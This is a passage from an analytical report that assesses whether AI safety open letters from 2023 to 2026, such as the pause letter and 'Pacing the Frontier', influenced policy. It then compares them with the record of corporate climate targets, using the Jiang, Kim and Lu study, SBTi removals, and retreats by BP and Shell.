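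A comparison group would help, though less than one might expect. Say that concern rose from 40% to 54% among people who had heard of the letter and from 36% to 47% among people who had not. (These numbers are invented.) Subtracting one rise from the other gives:

(54 − 40) − (47 − 36) = 14 − 11 = 3 points

But people who hear about open letters follow AI news more closely, so they probably also heard more about GPT-4. That could explain some or all of the three points.

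The same difficulty affects the July 2026 letter, which came out seven days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A frightening event makes it easier to collect signatures and makes governments more likely to act, so letters and policies will tend to appear together even if the letters have no effect.

### Surveys and experiments

Most polls about these letters measure agreement with the request, not whether the letter changed anyone's mind. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023) that 51% of Americans would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov polls with different wording put support at 58% to 61%. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published alongside its 2025 superintelligence statement, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none ever. Many of these people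 may have held that view before they heard of any letter.

In the most relevant study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) randomly assigned 10,800 people across three online experiments to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it and remained just as concerned about present harms such as bias.

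Because the researchers assigned the headlines at random, a new model or a Senate hearing cannot explain the difference. The experiment makes it plausible that a widely reported letter raises concern, at least briefly. It does not test the effect of the list of names, which is what makes an open letter unusual, or show that concern reported in a survey leads to changes in the law.

### The statement on extinction risk

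In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did many of the field's leading scientists. The statement was addressed to no one in particular and included no specific request, so there is no way to judge whether anyone complied.

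The Statement on AI Risk has the best evidence of influence of any letter from 2023, because politicians quoted it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it the following month in a speech ahead of the Bletchley summit. Both could have raised the subject without it.

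It is much less clear whether the statement changed policy. Sunak had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to discuss AI risks a week before it appeared. The signing companies kept building more capable models.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff speak about risks. They wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, support open criticism, and provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

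Some of what the letter requested has happened. OpenAI began releasing former staff from non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, shortly before the letter, after journalists reported on the agreements. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers internally or to the authorities, but not employees who go to the press. Protecting those employees was the boldest of the letter's four requests.

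The letter may have strengthened the case for the California law, but SB 1047, the bill the governor vetoed in 2024, already included whistleblower protections when the letter came out. OpenAI's handling of its employees' warnings before the July 2026 incident suggests that the problem persists.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

Signatories of the September 2025 call asked governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026. No such agreement existed on 5 December 2026, and one is very unlikely to appear in the remaining 26 days.

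In September 2026, the UN rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking the Human Rights Council for international red lines on AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November the secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods for checking risks. He wanted safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026), so countries could meet his timetable and still miss the letter's deadline by almost eleven months.

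The US is probably the largest obstacle. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. Later that autumn he talked about joint guardrails with China, but these were unspecified and involved only two countries, so they did not meet the signatories' request.

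The red lines call may not have prompted what Türk and Guterres said. Guterres had already been asking for limits on AI for years, and in 2023 he had set 2026 as the target for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### The superintelligence statement

The October 2025 statement had over 50,000 signatures when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The newsletter called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign a letter about AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. No country has adopted the ban the signatories wanted.

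Eleven months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is much closer to the request than anything before it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and certain systems that might lead to it, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). It has not passed.

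The wording shared by the bill and the statement suggests a connection, but the timing fits other explanations better. The two politicians introduced the bill about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and in the same month that Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress. If the statement had been the main cause, one might have expected a bill sooner.

### Smaller appeals

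Most of the other appeals are too vague to score. The scientists who asked in 2024 for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety were more precise, but companies seldom publish the figures needed to check. Anthropic moved toward doing so in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes how the company allocates computing power.

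The cyberdefence letter of August 2026 was probably less successful than it looks, because it mostly called for something its signatories were already starting to do. OpenAI signed it and a week later released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first. But Anthropic had been giving its best models to defenders since April, and OpenAI had its own security reasons for a limited release.

### Pacing the Frontier

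The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let countries "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results.

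The signatories want a pause to be possible later, with a third party to check that everybody complies. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 names on the first day, of which 267 were anonymous according to a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate of how many employees of each company signed that evening:

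| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are small, but senior staff were much more likely to sign than others. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all signed. Mowshowitz noticed hardly any signatories from xAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said that at some point AI might improve so fast that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic wrote, "We support this petition." Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

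The careful wording won signatures and made the letter harder to interpret. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024". He complained that readers and signatories might understand a phrase such as "address emerging risks" differently, since it could mean stopping models from hacking other companies or from replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was right, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was.

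A different objection is that having the right tools would not be enough to bring about a slowdown. The Internet Governance Project argued this in June against a similar proposal from Anthropic. It said that working out what to do is the easy part, and that rival states would neither trust each other to stop nor let foreigners inspect their most advanced technology. The two problems are partly linked, since a country that can detect cheating risks less by making a deal. But better tools would not help a government that doesn't want to pace AI at all, and Trump's speech to the UN came eight weeks after the letter.

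The US government has not publicly started the effort the employees asked for. The closest steps are its new AI dialogue with China and the channel for reporting incidents, either of which could support an agreement on pace. The letter set no deadline, so the fairest rating is "not done so far".

Other people responded faster. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published proposals for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier* on 5 August. They open with the letter and say they had spent most of a week working out the proposals, which is direct evidence of the letter's influence. The Center for American Progress took up the letter's phrase in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), before the September talks.

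The letter probably did less to change the minds of the companies' leaders. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* shows that Anthropic was already arguing in June for an agreement among several leading labs, with rules for when a pause would start and end. But leaders could learn from the letter that their rivals agreed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the need for coordination. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, and this is roughly what happened next.

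### Appeals from the heads of AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei went further than the letter he had signed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
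- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take the essay's first step whatever its rivals did, so that part is a voluntary commitment and the rest is a call to action. It kept the promise quickly. According to Amodei, evaluators had started work by 30 November. By then, a White House accord had backed similar steps for the whole industry, and METR had published its heavily redacted assessment from inside the company.

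The other two steps depend on people who have not agreed to them. Altman and Musk responded favourably, but in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, White found policymakers divided. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but objected to letting the company that was winning it help set the rules, especially just before its stock market listing. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) worried instead that Amodei wanted too little. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, whereas Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

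Amodei attributes his change of mind to the acceleration of AI research since the summer and to the Hugging Face attack. In June he had also said that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview made the risks undeniable. He doesn't credit the 2023 letter, and thinks a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

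On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own appeal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on a series of limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

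OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. If a model typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss:

loss = ln(perplexity), so ln(10) ≈ 2.30 and ln(8) ≈ 2.08

A lower perplexity means a better model. For example, labs might agree not to train a model with a perplexity below 8 (an invented figure) until they could monitor its behaviour to some standard.

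Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because companies measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve problems. It is also easy to game, and a limit would encourage labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

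No company has agreed to a limit yet, but OpenAI made its proposal only five days ago. The exchange has at least produced figures that labs normally keep secret, and there is a written record of what led to this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the downside of informing competitors, and Pachocki linked to Amodei's essay. Kaplan then said he was responding in kind. The July letter would be harder to credit with the disclosures, since all three men had signed it and may simply have acted on views they already held.

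### Did the letters fail?

The argument that the letters failed is that labs trained more powerful models after every one, and governments did not impose a pause, a ban or international red lines. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded Inflection and so had a commercial interest, told Axios that the pause letter had done harm because its "virtue signaling" lost the organisers the trust of AI developers.

The opposing view is that letters change what respectable people can discuss. Axios judged in 2023 that the organisers had failed to secure a pause but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. A later Axios article, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described a consensus among leading developers that they might soon need to slow down, which few of them would have said in March 2023.

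The months after the two letters of autumn 2025 help test whether letters alone can keep danger on the agenda, because no incident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack came just before them. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, governments signed the least demanding of the four summit declarations. Interest rose sharply only after Mythos Preview and the July attack. This suggests that incidents, more than letters, keep danger on the agenda.

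It does not rule out a slower effect, in which letters supply the ideas that officials reach for once something goes wrong. Several kinds of evidence could help to decide:

- Government emails and early drafts would show when officials began work on a policy and whether they mentioned a letter. Plans for the Bletchley summit that predated March 2023 would count heavily against the pause letter.
- An experiment could randomly show people a letter with its signatories, the same text without them, or a news report of an incident, then question everyone again a month later.
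- Researchers could compare the laws that politicians propose after an incident with earlier letters. If letters matter, the proposals should contain ideas from them that the incident itself would not suggest. A ban on superintelligence after a break-in by existing models might be an example.

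## How corporate climate targets turned out

Few AI safety promises have deadlines, and most are too recent to give a reliable rate of follow-through. Corporate climate targets are a useful comparison because companies have been setting them for longer. Like the AI promises, most are voluntary and public, but they usually include an amount and a year. More than a thousand companies had targets that ended in 2020. About 61% of those companies reported meeting them, and almost a third never reported an outcome. Since then, several large companies have weakened or dropped harder targets before their deadlines.

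### How researchers sorted the 2020 targets

The main evidence comes from *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), which followed 1,041 companies that had each reported an emissions target ending in 2020. They reported these targets to CDP, a nonprofit that surveys companies about their emissions every year. Together, the companies directly emitted about 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2020, roughly 5% of the world total.

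Companies divide their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what they emit directly, for example from furnaces and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity and heat they buy. Scope 3 covers all other emissions connected with the business, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the products. The researchers kept only targets for scope 1 or 2, because companies have more control over those emissions and measure them more reliably. Each target also had to cover more than 80% of the emissions in its scope and run for more than three years.

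The researchers then sorted the targets by what each company had last told CDP:

- Achieved: the company reported that it had met the target, in 2020 or earlier.
- Failed: the company was still reporting on the target in 2021, when it gave CDP its 2020 results, and had not met it.
- Disappeared: the company stopped reporting on the target before 2021 without having met it.

Many companies had more than one target. The researchers classed a company as "failed" if any of its targets failed, and as "achieved" if none failed and it met at least one, even if another had disappeared. They left out companies that had stopped answering CDP's survey altogether.

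By these rules, 633 companies achieved their targets, 88 failed, and 320 had targets that disappeared. The companies reported CDP's data themselves, but the researchers found that the failed companies had cut their emissions less than the successful ones.

### From 61% to 92%

The success rate depends mostly on what one assumes about the 320 companies whose targets disappeared.

| Assumption about the disappeared targets | Companies that met their targets | Success rate |
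|---|---|---|
| All of them failed | 633 of 1,041 | 61% |
| Leave them out | 633 of 721 | 88% |
| The same share succeeded as in the researchers' partial check | About 751 of 1,041 | 72% |
| All of them succeeded | 953 of 1,041 | 92% |

The partial check covered companies with absolute targets, which limit total emissions instead of emissions per unit of output. These companies had stopped mentioning their targets but still reported their emissions, so Jiang and colleagues could work out the results. They found that 63.2% would have missed. If that held for all 320 companies, about 118 would have succeeded:

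320 × (1 − 0.632) ≈ 118

(633 + 118) / 1,041 ≈ 72%

This is probably the most realistic of the four figures, although companies with other kinds of target may have done better or worse. The 88% figure uses only known results, so it would be right only if the companies that did not report their results had met their targets as often as those that did.

### Why targets disappeared

Finnair, Finland's national airline, had a climate target for 2020, but when that year arrived, its financial statements did not mention it. The airline had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Net zero means cutting emissions as far as possible and removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as the company still emits.

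Jiang and colleagues think some of the 320 companies quietly removed a target they expected to miss, while others replaced theirs with a more ambitious one. On average, the 320 cut their emissions about as much as companies that met their targets, but they were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020.

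Targets disappeared more often in industries with high emissions. In the energy sector, only two companies admitted missing their targets, but about 39% had targets that disappeared. Counting only admitted failures would therefore have made energy companies look as if they were doing well, although their sector had one of the two lowest success rates.

Disclosure laws did not clearly keep companies from dropping their targets. About a third of companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure had targets that disappeared, compared with about a fifth elsewhere. Companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it, or companies elsewhere may report their successes less accurately. Targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press and among companies whose emissions received more news coverage, but this does not show that journalism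 was the cause.

### Few penalties for failing

Most companies that missed their targets did not publicise it. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of these 88 companies. Only 26 acknowledged the result, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". Twelve companies that met their targets issued press releases about their results, but none of those that missed did.

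News outlets covered 48 of the companies that met their targets, three of those that missed them and none of those whose targets had disappeared. Anyone relying on the news would have concluded that 94% of companies (48 of 51) met their targets.

The researchers looked for four kinds of penalty:

- a fall in the share price or unusual trading when the results came out
- more environmental proposals from shareholders, which they could check only for American companies
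- more negative news coverage of the company's environmental record
- lower environmental scores from two ratings providers, MSCI and Asset4

To test the market's reaction, they looked at the days around three events: CDP's release of the results to investors in October 2021, the publication of the companies' own reports, and any news coverage. To test for the other penalties, they compared changes at companies that missed their targets with changes over the same period at companies that met them. They found no statistically significant penalty of any kind in the main tests.

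Further tests suggested that the lack of a detectable penalty was not explained by investors having reacted earlier, the missed targets being unusually ambitious, the pandemic providing an excuse, or emissions mattering little in some industries. The one exception was that MSCI gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets. But the sample included only 88 companies that missed their targets, so the tests could easily have overlooked a small penalty.

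The three failures that made the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. Around the time of the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected given the market's movements, and FedEx's did 4.2% worse. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but the results fit the idea that failures go unpunished because few people hear about them. All three companies had acknowledged missing their targets, so the little punishment there was may have fallen on the more honest companies.

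Announcing a target brought clearer benefits. Of the companies in the study, 89 had news coverage when they announced their 2020 targets, but only 51 had any when the targets expired. In an earlier version of the study, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023), companies' MSCI environmental scores rose by 3.9% after they set targets, their Asset4 scores by 2.1%, and a measure of long-term environmental news sentiment by 1.3%. These gains are modest, but they come years before anyone can tell whether a company has kept its promise.

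*Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) identified 2,417 announcements and found that share prices fell in response. They fell more when a company's plans were credible, and the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more. This suggests that investors could partly distinguish serious targets from empty ones and expected the serious ones to cost money.

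### Why the 2020 rate is probably too high

Many of the targets were fairly easy. The average target required a total cut of about 24%, or roughly 3% a year. Companies that bought electricity from a grid that was getting cleaner could have achieved part of this without doing anything. The researchers measured a target's length from its base year, the year against which a company measures its cuts, so a company could have made some of the promised cuts before announcing the target.

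A company can also lower its reported scope 2 emissions through accounting, by buying renewable energy certificates while using the same electricity from the same grid. Weaver, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *An audit of corporate decarbonisation ambition against low carbon futures*, cite growing evidence that this accounting method understates emissions and does little to increase the supply of renewable power.

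Tonello reports in *Emission Impossible* that median scope 2 emissions among S&P 500 companies, about 500 large American firms, fell by about 59% between 2021 and 2025 when the companies counted their energy contracts and certificates. The fall was about 39% when they used the average emissions of their local grids.

The deadline also fell in the first year of the pandemic. Many companies did less business in 2020 and so burned less fuel, which made it easier to meet a limit on total emissions. Companies with targets per unit of output may have found them harder to meet, because a half-empty factory or aircraft still uses a lot of energy. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the pandemic may have affected the results, but they do not adjust the success rate for it.

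Finally, the companies in the sample were unusual. They all answered CDP's questions, and they were more valuable and had better environmental records than other companies that answered. Companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse records. The researchers suggest that some may have noticed how little happened to companies that missed their targets, and set targets they did not intend to meet. For all these reasons, a forecaster should expect a lower success rate for the targets that end in 2030.

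### What is known about 2025 and 2030

No comparable count seems to exist yet for targets that ended in 2025. CDP gave investors the 2020 results in October 2021, so on the same schedule the 2025 results would not reach them until October 2026. For now there are individual cases, such as the Swiss bank UBS, which moved a 2025 target to 2035.

Estimates for 2030 vary widely. The consultancy PwC's *Third Annual State of Decarbonization Report*, published in April 2026, found that 69% of companies were on track to meet their scope 1 and 2 targets, up from 67% the year before. PwC extrapolated from emissions that just over 3,500 companies reported to CDP, according to the sustainability news site Trellis.

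Tonello reports that 58% of S&P 500 companies with scope 1 targets said their direct emissions had stayed level or risen since 2021. For companies with scope 3 targets, the figure was 62%. Only 24% of the sustainability executives polled were confident about most of their company's targets.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. PwC combined companies' own emissions (scope 1) with those from purchased electricity (scope 2), where companies have made much more progress. A company could also have made large cuts before 2021 and still be on schedule. But both figures measure only progress, and companies that are behind can still rewrite their targets, as many did before 2020.

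PwC's reports suggest that companies are becoming less eager to raise their climate ambitions. In *From ambition to execution* (2025), 37% of companies were raising them and 16% were scaling them back. A year later, 23% had raised them and 18% had lowered them.

Researchers also disagree about how demanding the 2030 targets are. Weaver and colleagues found that companies' near-term targets were consistent with a steep path to net zero, but that their commitments for 2050 fell short. By contrast, NewClimate Institute's *Slow improvement in companies' climate targets threatened by potential new offsetting loophole* (2024) found that the pledges of 51 of the world's largest companies amounted to an average cut of 30% by 2030, less than the 43% needed to limit warming to 1.5°C.

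Part of the reason may be that Weaver and colleagues left out scope 3 and took the stated targets as given, while the research group NewClimate warned against taking them at face value. A year later, NewClimate and the campaign group Carbon Market Watch reviewed 20 global brands. Eco-Business' *Misleading accounting practices and irregular disclosures prompt calls to regulate* reports that they found creative accounting and heavy use of carbon credits obscured the companies' actual progress. Carbon credits let a company pay for emission cuts elsewhere instead of making its own.

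### Commitments removed from the public list

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) checks whether companies' targets are consistent with the Paris climate agreement. A company that commits to setting a target has 24 months to submit one for approval. SBTi's *Final campaign evaluation report published, including commitments removed* (2024) covers 971 companies that joined a campaign between 2019 and 2021. By March 2024, 84% had set an approved target, but SBTi removed the net-zero commitments of 239 companies in the campaign, about a quarter.

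The 239 companies had failed to get a target approved in time. About half of the companies that answered SBTi's survey said that scope 3 was too much of a challenge. In *'Commitment removed'*, Stone names Microsoft, Unilever and Procter & Gamble among the companies affected. The removals do not mean that the 239 companies gave up on cutting emissions. About 60% of them had approved near-term targets, and a company can keep a net-zero goal without SBTi's approval.

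Openly withdrawing a climate commitment attracts more attention than letting its deadline pass, and few companies did it. Of the 531 ended commitments counted in an article on InvestMacro, 497 had expired and companies had withdrawn only 16.

Until early 2023, SBTi deleted expired commitments from its list without announcing it. Kaspereit (2025), in *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets*, reconstructed the list from 1,379 archived copies of SBTi's website. He found that researchers using only the current list could miss up to a quarter of the companies that took part in the early years. Some companies that had left the list kept describing their targets as "science-based" without saying that SBTi had never approved them.

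Leaving out a quarter of the companies can change a success rate a lot. Suppose 1,000 companies commit to setting a target, 600 set one, and SBTi deletes 250 of the other 400 from its list. The success rate then appears to be 80% (600 of 750) instead of 60%.

SBTi now marks these companies "commitment removed" and keeps them on the list. It announced the change in November 2022 and gave companies until the end of January 2023 to leave without being marked. Studies of removals from 2023 onwards will therefore miss the companies that left before this deadline.

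Companies are still joining the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) much faster than they are leaving. The number with approved net-zero targets rose by 61% in 2025, to 2,325 (SBTi 2026). That is good evidence that companies still want to make these promises, but most of the deadlines are many years away.

### Oil companies and other public retreats

In 2020 the oil company BP promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030. It lowered the figure to 25% in 2023 and later dropped the cut, according to World Energy Data's *BP drops climate targets in pivot back to oil and gas*. BP now plans to produce between 2.3 and 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, compared with 2.36 million in 2024.

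Shell made a smaller change in March 2024. Bloomberg's *Shell Weakens 2030 Emissions-Cut Target in Move Away From Clean Power* reports that Shell loosened its 2030 target and dropped the one for 2035, but kept its ambition to reach net zero by 2050.

*Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) shows how hard such changes can be to find. Shell put the new figures in small print on page 49 of a report. The American bank Wells Fargo disclosed one change in a drop-down section of its website. Several companies described their changes with neutral words such as "revisited" or "replaced". The table also includes PepsiCo, which weakened its goals in 2025, according to Trellis' *It's time we all come to grips with today's emissions-reduction reality*.

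| Company | Earlier target | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| BP | Cut oil and gas output by 40% by 2030 | Lowered the cut to 25%, then dropped it |
| Shell | Cut the carbon intensity of its energy by 20% by 2030 and 45% by 2035 | Changed the first target to 15–20% and dropped the second |
| HSBC | Net zero in its operations, travel and supply chain by 2030 | Changed to a 40% cut by 2030, with net zero by 2050 |
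| PepsiCo | Net zero by 2040 | Moved to 2050, with weaker goals for 2030 |
| UBS | A target for 2025 | Moved to 2035 |
| Volvo | Cut emissions by 75% by 2030 | Changed to 65–75% |
| Tractor Supply | Several climate targets | Dropped all of them |

These examples don't show how common the problem is, because Tatlow and Trellis chose them to illustrate it. They do show that companies rewrite promises in different ways. Tonello distinguishes three kinds of change. A technical correction changes the calculation but keeps the ambition. A reset responds to original assumptions that no longer hold. A retreat lowers the ambition without a credible replacement. Outsiders will often struggle to tell a reset from a retreat, since both can produce the same new target.

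Seven leading oil companies cut their low-carbon investment by almost two thirds in 2025, according to Holder's *Oil and gas majors slashed low carbon spending by 65 per cent*. The cut helps to show that "retreat" is the better description, whatever the companies call it.

Companies set many of these targets without knowing how they would meet them, which partly explains the outcome. Alison Taylor, a business professor at New York University, told Trellis that the usual advice had been to aim too high in order to show ambition and encourage change. Another sustainability leader recalled company lawyers approving a net-zero commitment very quickly, something the person considered unthinkable today.

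### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks also made climate promises as a group. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021 with UN support, had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Members began leaving after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers had also alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors.

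The Net-Zero Banking Alliance closed on 3 October 2025, after its remaining members voted that it should stop being a membership organisation. It left its guidance online for any bank to use. A similar group for asset managers survived by loosening its membership terms. Later that month, it stopped requiring members to commit to aligning their portfolios with net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

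A bank can leave a climate alliance without dropping its own targets, so counting every departure as a broken climate promise would exaggerate how many banks had changed their targets. As of March 2025, Wells Fargo had abandoned both its 2050 goal and its interim 2030 goals, but the other five major American banks still had their own commitments, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, considered those commitments too weak.

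### Whether companies revise costly, distant pledges more often

Companies seem to revise costly targets more often than cheap ones. Targets for 2020 disappeared more often in high-emission industries, and BP and Shell both retreated from targets that conflicted with their main business. In the poll Tonello reports, 55% of executives named cost, returns or competition for capital as a likely reason to adjust or delay a target.

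Jiang and colleagues, however, found that companies with more ambitious 2020 targets were no more likely to miss them. But a company may drop a hard target before it can miss it, and the size of a cut is a poor measure of how hard it is to make. A software company may be able to cut its emissions 30% by changing its electricity contract, while a steelmaker might have to replace a furnace to cut 10%. Kaspereit also cites a 2024 study by Bolay and colleagues, who found that companies with more ambitious targets made less progress, except when SBTi had approved the targets.

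It is much less clear that distant pledges are more fragile. Climate Action 100+, an investor group, tracks 168 companies with high emissions. In one annual review, seven had let short-term targets expire without renewing them, and four had removed theirs. None had dropped its overall net-zero ambition, according to Sustainable Investor's *Short-term Emissions Reduction Targets "Crucial"*. Shell likewise dropped its 2035 target but kept its 2050 target.

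Companies may keep their 2050 pledges mainly because the pledges require little of them for now. A London School of Economics study of 2,000 listed companies found that only 2% had disclosed plans to move money away from high-carbon assets or match their spending to their long-term goals (Insurance Journal, *Most Corporate Climate Transition Plans Aren't Credible, Study Finds*, 2025). Another report, covered by ESG Dive, found that only 16% of the world's 4,000 largest companies were on track for net-zero operations by 2050. The SBTi removals also fit this explanation, because companies lost their net-zero commitments when they had to submit a detailed target for approval.

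Distant pledges also have more time in which to change. If a company has a 5% chance of weakening any target in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that it does so before the deadline is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of years

That comes to 14% for a three-year target, 40% for a ten-year target and 79% for a thirty-year target, even though the yearly risk is the same. To find out whether long pledges are more fragile, researchers would need to compare how often per year companies weaken short and long targets of similar cost. The Net Zero Tracker, where Tatlow works, records changes to companies' targets, so some of the data for this may already exist.

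## Whether pledging changes what firms do

Jiang and colleagues found that about 61% of companies with climate targets for 2020 reported meeting them, but some would have cut their emissions just as much without a target. Researchers estimate what a pledge changed by comparing firms that pledged with similar firms that did not. They have mostly found that environmental pledges nobody checked had small, brief or undetectable effects. The evidence is somewhat better for programmes with independent checks.

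### Comparing pledgers with similar firms

Suppose firms that pledged cut their emissions by 10% over five years, and similar firms without a pledge cut theirs by 8%. Cleaner electricity, better technology and new laws affect both groups, so the 8% is an estimate of what the pledging firms would have done anyway:

10% − 8% = 2 percentage points

The added effect is 2 points, only a fifth of the cut that the pledging firms could advertise.

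This comparison works only if both groups would have made the same cuts without the pledge, and firms that pledge may differ from the start. If the pledging firms would have cut 9.5% under their existing plans, the real effect is half a point. The comparison can also understate the effect. If publicity about the pledges pushed the other firms to cut 8% when both groups would otherwise have cut 6%, the real effect on the pledging firms is 4 points.

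Researchers reduce the problem by matching each pledging firm with a non-pledging firm of similar size, industry and past emissions. They also use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed, so that a constant gap between the groups cancels out. Neither method helps much if a firm decided to cut emissions just before it pledged, for reasons unrelated to the pledge.

A firm can also miss its target and still do more than it would have without the pledge. If it promised a 30% cut, achieved 20% and would otherwise have achieved 12%, the pledge added 8 percentage points. *Decarbonization Commitments* (Kacperczyk, 2025) reports that 72% of pledging companies were behind schedule over ten years, with a median shortfall of 3.1 percentage points a year. These figures show poor follow-through, but without a comparison group they provide little evidence of how much the pledges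 changed what firms did.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India and years of falling public trust. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but members set their own pollution goals and assessed their own progress. The association could expel a company for persistently ignoring the rules, but it had never done so by the time *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) evaluated the programme.

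King and Lenox used data on the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including years before the programme began. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much a facility of a given size and industry would normally emit. A firm improved on this measure if its facilities became cleaner relative to similar ones.

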